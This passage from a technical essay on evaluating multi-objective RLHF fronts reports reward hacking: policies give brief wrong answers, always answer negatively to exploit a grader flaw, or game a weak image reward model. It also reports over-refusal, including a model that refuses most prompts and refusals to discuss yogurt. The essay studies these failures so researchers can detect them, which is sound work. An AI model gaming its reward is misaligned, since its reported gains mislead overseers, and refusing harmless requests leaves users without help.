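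The problem was much milder when the rewards rose together. Yuan and colleagues also trained on helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from one learned reward model, ArmoRM. AMRP raised the average score on new prompts only from 78.92 to 79.50. ArmoRM also produced those test scores, so even this small gain could come from exploiting the reward model. Yuan and colleagues say that AMRP does not validate the rewards.

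### Bad weights or a bad scorer?

One could reasonably object that these failures are not reward hacking, because correctness and brevity are both legitimate goals and the scorers measured them accurately. A model that gives short wrong answers may be at a point on the Pareto front that few people would choose.

Li, Woo and colleagues' definition allows for this. In the three-action model, suppose that the user gives correctness a weight of w_P and brevity a smaller weight of w_A. The policy that guesses counts as hacking only if

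ρ × w_P > w_A

If the user values correctness and brevity equally, guessing is the better policy, and the Qwen3-4B results support this. Neither the guessing model nor the TAG model dominates the other on the shares of correct and brief responses. With equal weights on these shares, the guessing model scores 0.60, the TAG model 0.57 and the correctness-only model 0.35. Training on the equal sum therefore worked, and the mistake was to choose equal weights. The TAG model is the best of the three when correctness has between about 56% and 89% of the weight.

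The objection doesn't hold for the run weighted 90/10. Under those weights, its model scores 0.28, while the TAG model scores 0.46 and the correctness-only model 0.47. Training therefore failed to find much better policies that existed for the same objective. The run that credited only the lower of the two rewards failed in the same way. That reward favored responses that were both correct and brief, but the model produced them 20.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% for TAG.

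Yuan and colleagues' equal-weight model also falls short by its own standard. DRBO-delta beats it on all three measures, as does a model trained with twice as much weight on accuracy as on each of the other rewards, which scored 45.92, 97.17 and 97.06. A policy that maximized the equal-weight sum could not be beaten on all three rewards. The benchmarks differ from the training problems, so this is not a strict proof, but the gaps are large enough that poor optimization is the likely explanation.

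Re-scoring can detect a bad scorer, but not bad weights or failed training. With a second answer checker and a second token counter, one would still find that 20.7% of the guessing model's responses are correct and all are brief, so its measured brevity gain would not shrink. Finding bad weights requires asking what users want. To find failed training, one can score every available model at each weighting and check whether the model trained for that weighting scores highest.

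Hypervolume would also hide the problem. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the guessing model alone has a hypervolume of 0.207 and the correctness-only model 0.100, so the guessing model appears about twice as good.

Re-scoring with a better scorer does reveal reward hacking when the original scorer is at fault. In another of Li, Woo and colleagues' experiments, the second reward was given for any negative final answer, imitating a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the problems had negative answers, but after training on the sum of the rewards, Qwen3-4B gave a negative answer every time. A sound grader would have exposed this immediately. Similarly, in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on CLIP, a weak reward model that predicted human preferences only 60% of the time. The generator's CLIP score rose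 by 7%, while its score from a stronger reward model fell by 4%.

Both kinds of fault occur on fronts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The GAPO model that refused most prompts did so because of its reward weights, and a held-out scorer could reasonably give it a high harmlessness score too. The refusals to discuss yogurt in the MAESTRO comparison came from a faulty scorer, so re-scoring exposed them.

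## How can a front be measured so that its gains can be trusted?

Even a sound scorer gives inflated results when researchers report the same scores they used to choose a model. Suppose a team trains eleven equally good models and measures each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of eleven such errors is, on average, 1.59 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning model looks about 0.16 better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect, which is that the highest of several estimates tends to be too high even when each estimate is unbiased. Measuring the winner again on fresh prompts removes this bias.

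Researchers have many chances to select in this way when they produce a front. They choose a checkpoint, a penalty strength and a learning rate, sometimes separately for each weight vector, and then often drop dominated points.

### Fronts made of noise

Dropping dominated points can create a front from measurement error alone. If all eleven models are equally good on both objectives and their scores differ only by independent errors on the two axes, about three of them will look Pareto-optimal (the expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11, or 3.02). A line through these points always slopes downwards, because a non-dominated point that scores higher on one axis must score lower on the other. The plot would therefore show a trade-off between the objectives even though the models don't differ on either.

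In *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, Branke (2023) lists three errors that noise can cause: a dominated solution may get onto the front, a non-dominated one may be missing from it, and a user may pick the wrong solution because its plotted position is wrong. Scores on standard metrics can even improve as noise increases. In a small example, Branke raised the noise level from 0.01 to 0.2 without changing the solutions. A metric called R2, which averages the lowest weighted objective value in the set over many weightings, improved from 12.75 to 7.06. Branke's corrected version simulates a user who chooses by the noisy values, then evaluates that choice by its true values. It got slightly worse, from 12.96 to 13.41.

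The same correction would work for language models. For each weight vector, a team can pick the best model on one set of scores and report that model's weighted sum on a fresh set. Branke leaves a similar correction for hypervolume to future work.

In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) offer a partial substitute. They tuned two kinds of classifier on a credit dataset for both precision and recall, and kept the settings that were non-dominated on validation data. Some of these were dominated on test data. Dropping them then would overstate the result, because a user relying on validation scores might have chosen one. Feurer and colleagues therefore calculate two hypervolumes on the test data, an optimistic one from the settings that turned out best and a pessimistic one from those that turned out worst.

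After 500 trials, the random forest had a validation hypervolume of 0.656, ahead of the linear model's 0.634. On test data, its pessimistic value was 0.572 and its optimistic value 0.638. The linear model's optimistic value was 0.592, so the ranges overlapped and Feurer and colleagues declared no winner. Between 200 and 500 trials, the random forest's validation hypervolume rose while its pessimistic test value fell from 0.606 to 0.572. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) makes the related theoretical point that a model on the measured front may be close to a truly Pareto-optimal one on only some of the objectives.

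Noise can also mislead the search for a front. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2021) tested a standard method that picks each new trial by how much hypervolume it should add. With noise equal to 5% of each objective's range, the method spent its trials near points whose scores had been inflated by noise, and it returned a front with its points clustered together. A team that tunes its weight vectors or penalties by hypervolume runs the same risk.

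This kind of bias also occurs with human raters. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap this size can arise by chance. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best one therefore tends to report a score inflated by chance. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4.

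### Why a second scorer may repeat the error

Testing on fresh prompts removes gains that came from luck, but a second scorer can have the same systematic errors as the first. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies this problem in decisions such as pricing and medical treatment. Researchers in these areas often fit a model that predicts outcomes, use it to choose the best decisions, and then estimate the benefit with a similar model. Many believe that fitting the second model on separate data makes the estimate trustworthy.

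Checking a prediction with a second model fitted to separate data does not expose the error if both models have the same wrong form. In a version of the paper's simplest example, the true outcome rises steadily with the size of a treatment, reaches 1 at a size of 0.9, and then drops to 0 at a size of 1. The best-fitting straight line through the origin has a slope of 0.95 and fits well over most of the range, with an average squared error of about 0.03. But it recommends a size of 1 and predicts an outcome of 0.95 there, when the true outcome is 0. With plenty of data, a line fitted to a separate sample will be nearly the same and will give the same wrong prediction.

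More flexible models need regularization, which pulls their estimates towards simple patterns where data are scarce. This produces errors that recur from sample to sample. Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations so that no assignment could raise expected employment. Model-based evaluation still estimated gains of around 60%, and the gains persisted when re-estimated with models fitted to resampled data. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. Those gains may still be real, and one of the teams has since produced estimates that don't rely on a predictive model. Of 55 papers that Bastani and colleagues reviewed, 53 relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 of those used exactly the same model to choose decisions and to evaluate them.

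None of this work concerns language models, but a reward model serves the same purpose as these outcome models: it predicts how people would judge responses they have not seen. The straight line fails for the same reason as a reward model that has learned to favour length from short answers only. Alignment researchers have the advantage that they can always show a new response to a person and ask for a judgment, whereas nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in another city.

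### One extreme point can decide a hypervolume comparison

An extreme result from one method can also reverse the hypervolume ranking of two others, because the reference point is often set just beyond the worst scores in the comparison. *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the worst point across all runs and methods for several of its benchmarks, with a 1% offset. Lee and colleagues set the reference point a tenth of the range below the lowest score on each objective.

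Suppose method A has policies scoring (0, 5) and (5, 0), and method B has policies scoring (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). These sets come from an example in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020), with the axes flipped so that higher is better. The table shows the results of Lee and colleagues' rule before and after adding a third method, C, which has trained one policy so hard on the first objective that it scores (12, −10).

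| Methods compared | Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (−0.5, −0.5) | 5.25 | 14.25 |
| A, B and C | (−1.2, −11.5) | 77.3 | 74.6 |

B leads by a wide margin until C is added, and then A leads, although no response from A or B has changed. With the reference point this low, each unit of width on the first axis adds at least 11.5 to the area, and A reaches 5 on that axis while B reaches only 4. Points like C's do occur, for example with the model that Li and colleagues trained only on harmlessness.

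The remedy is to choose the hypervolume's reference point without looking at the methods' results. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) sets it from randomly sampled solutions, because the methods it compares differ so widely. For language models, the reference model's average scores are a natural basis for the point. However, a policy that scores below the reference point on either objective adds nothing to the hypervolume, and policies at the ends of a front often score below the reference model on one objective. Setting the point two standard deviations below the reference model's averages would allow most of these policies to count. There is no agreed distance, and a more distant point gives more weight to the ends of the front, so it is safer to choose two points in advance and report both hypervolumes.

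### A protocol

The following protocol is a proposal. Most of its steps have precedents, but no published front appears to have gone through all of them.

1. Assign the scorers before training. Each objective needs one reward model for training, another for choosing checkpoints and settings, and a third for the reported scores, each with its own prompts. The reporting scorer should differ from the training one in both its pretrained network and its annotators, because shared origins produce shared errors. The cost is two more reward models per objective. If a team has to split one pool of 300,000 comparisons three ways, the theoretical limit that Aouad and colleagues derived falls by only about 4%, but all three scorers will then learn the same annotators' habits.

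2. Repeat the comparison with a gold reward model for each objective, as Zhou and colleagues did in their synthetic experiment. Plotting the learned reward models' scores beside the gold scores would show how much each weight vector's result is inflated and whether the ends fold back. This takes a second full sweep, and gold models lack the habits that human annotators share. A team could imitate one such habit by adding a bonus for length to the labels on both objectives and leaving it out of the evaluation.

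3. Score several checkpoints from every run and record their KL divergence. Otherwise a method can win simply by training further. A comparison at equal KL divergence shows which method gains more from the same distance, and the curve along the run shows whether the held-out score has already started to fall. Equal KL divergence is a fair basis only for similar methods, since reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling reach the same quality at very different distances. For dissimilar methods, it is better to compare the checkpoints that the selection scorer picks. The extra cost is mostly in generating text. Eight checkpoints at eleven weight vectors require 88 sets of responses per method.

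4. Plot every weight vector in the sweep, in order, including the dominated points. A folded end consists of dominated points, so a plot without them hides the fault. In the re-scored MAESTRO comparison on HH-RLHF, for instance, removing dominated points would have deleted the half of each front where the models refused harmless questions. All methods should also have the same number of weight vectors. This step costs nothing except a tidy plot.

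5. Save the responses, re-score them with the reporting scorers, and publish them. This gives the share of gain retained, and other researchers can repeat the test when better scorers appear. With 2,000 prompts, eleven weight vectors and two objectives, it takes 44,000 scores per method, which is cheap next to training.

6. Ask people to compare responses at both ends of the front and in the middle. Reward models are most likely to fail at the ends, while the middle shows whether the compromise is real. Raters should judge each objective separately. At each end, they should also compare the policy with its neighbour from the same method, such as the one trained at a weight of 0.7. If they prefer the neighbour on the very objective that has all the weight at the end, the front folds there. This is the most expensive step.

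The re-scored results also need error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between two models' scores on each prompt instead of comparing their averages. If the two models' scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference without requiring more data. However, several responses to one prompt are not independent measurements. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

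### How many human comparisons?

The number of comparisons depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose raters prefer one model's responses with probability p. To distinguish this from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (known as 80% power), a study needs about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

independent comparisons. The table also gives the number for 90% power and the gap in reward that each win rate implies under the Bradley-Terry model.

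| Win rate | Implied reward gap | Comparisons, 80% power | Comparisons, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,900 | 6,560 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 85 | 113 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language-model judges in medicine, gives nearly the same figure for the last case, about 114. Halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

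By this standard, the existing tests are small. Zhou and colleagues and Li and colleagues gave their judges samples of 83 to 129 prompts, which are large enough to reliably detect only win rates of about 62% to 65% or more. Small tests have long been common in language research. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reported that human evaluations of summaries usually used 50 to 100 samples. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 97 human-evaluation experiments from a major 2019 conference and found that only 24% reported any significance test.

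Comparing two methods at three positions on the front and on two objectives takes six tests, which at 780 comparisons each is 4,680 comparisons. If the methods did not differ, six independent tests at the 5% level would still find at least one false difference about 26% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the tests brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but each test then needs around 1,200 comparisons.

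Rater error further increases the number of comparisons needed. If one model is better on 55% of prompts, raters as accurate as the *Safe RLHF* crowdworkers (about 81%) would prefer it on only 53.1%, and detecting that smaller difference takes about 2,000 comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that open-ended prompts also require more judgements because they produce smaller preference margins.

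The price is significant but not prohibitive. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) paid participants $4 for a 12-question survey comparing written arguments, plus $1 for passing attention checks. At the resulting 40 or 50 cents per comparison, 4,680 comparisons would cost roughly $2,000 before platform fees. Participants took about a minute per question, and comparing long chatbot responses would take longer and cost more. The comparisons could easily cost a small academic group more than training, since Lee and colleagues' whole MORLHF sweep took only about 102 GPU hours.

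A group that can't afford this can still run 200 comparisons per test, provided it reports that a test of this size could miss an advantage much smaller than a 60% win rate. It can also use a language-model judge for the remaining weight vectors, after using the human-rated ones to check that the judge's biases do not favour one method.

### Objections to held-out scoring

Researchers naturally train on the best reward model they have, so the held-out one may be worse. In the earlier normal-distribution example with independent errors, raising the variance of the held-out scorer's errors from 1 to 4 would lower the share of the gain it shows from 50% to 32%. Such noise doesn't create or reverse gains. The noisier scorer needs about 2.5 times as many prompts for the same certainty, but prompts are easy to add.

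Systematic errors are harder to handle. A held-out scorer that penalizes long answers could give a lower score to a real improvement in completeness. When the training and held-out scorers rank two methods differently, at least one scorer is wrong, but the scores alone cannot show which. Prompts where the scorers differ are a good use of a limited budget for human ratings, though estimating the overall win rate requires a separate random sample. A team could also train on the weaker scorer and keep the better one for reporting. The resulting models would be somewhat worse, but that matters little in a paper that compares methods, and the team can retrain the winning method on the better scorer before deployment.

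Using the same training scorer for every method makes a comparison fair only if the scorer's errors affect every method equally. If method A truly gains 1.0 and method B gains 0.7, but exploitation adds 0.2 to A's score and 0.8 to B's, the measured gains are 1.2 and 1.5, and B wrongly ranks first. A shared training scorer is reasonable for comparing two variants of one algorithm that train on the same rewards to the same KL divergence, but it is poorly suited to comparing reinforcement learning, imitation and prompting, because they differ in how freely they can exploit the scorer's errors. The familiar scorers are still worth reporting for comparison with earlier papers, alongside a held-out scorer that is also the same for every method.

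### Checking scorers as policies improve

A scorer that passed its tests before training needs checking again afterwards, but the usual check can become less informative as the policy improves. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, analyse tasks in which an output must meet two requirements to succeed. A verifier scores only one of them. The audit takes fresh outputs from the policy and measures how often a successful output gets a higher score than a failed one, which is a statistic called AUC. Guessing gives 0.5. If q is the share of failed outputs that already meet the verifier's own requirement, then

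AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

where A_own is the AUC against failures of the verifier's own requirement, and A_cross is the AUC against outputs that fail only the other one. A perfect verifier has A_own = 1 and A_cross = 0.5, because it has no information about the other requirement. Its AUC is therefore 1 − q/2, which falls towards 0.5 as the policy masters the requirement.

In one experiment, a model had to solve school mathematics problems and put its answers in a required format. Training raised its success rate from 30% to 65% and q from 0.16 to 0.96. The format verifier's AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.506, which is close to chance, although the verifier still separated correctly formatted answers from incorrectly formatted ones almost perfectly.

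Retraining a verifier in response to such an audit can make it less accurate. In another experiment, models designed software for processing heart recordings, and a verifier checked whether each design fitted the hardware's limits. Cieślak and Łubiński retrained the verifier on the improved policy's outputs, labelled by overall success. Its AUC for detecting hardware violations in the original policy's designs fell from 1.000 to between 0.52 and 0.91, depending on the set-up. Using the correct hardware labels prevented most of this loss, but in one of four set-ups the AUC still fell to 0.765 because the new outputs contained so few violations. Mixing the original policy's designs into the training data restored it to 1.000.

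These verifiers were small, and Cieślak and Łubiński limit their claim to audits that judge one component by the overall outcome. Asking raters about each objective separately avoids that mistake, but failures are still scarce, probably most of all at the ends of a front. A policy trained only on harmlessness produces few harmful responses, so its outputs are a poor test of whether the scorer can still tell harmful from harmless. In the mathematics experiment, 84 of every 100 failed answers initially had a formatting error, but only 4 did after training, so the same check would have needed about 21 times as many labelled failures. The data used to retrain or re-test a harmlessness scorer should therefore still include harmful responses from earlier models.
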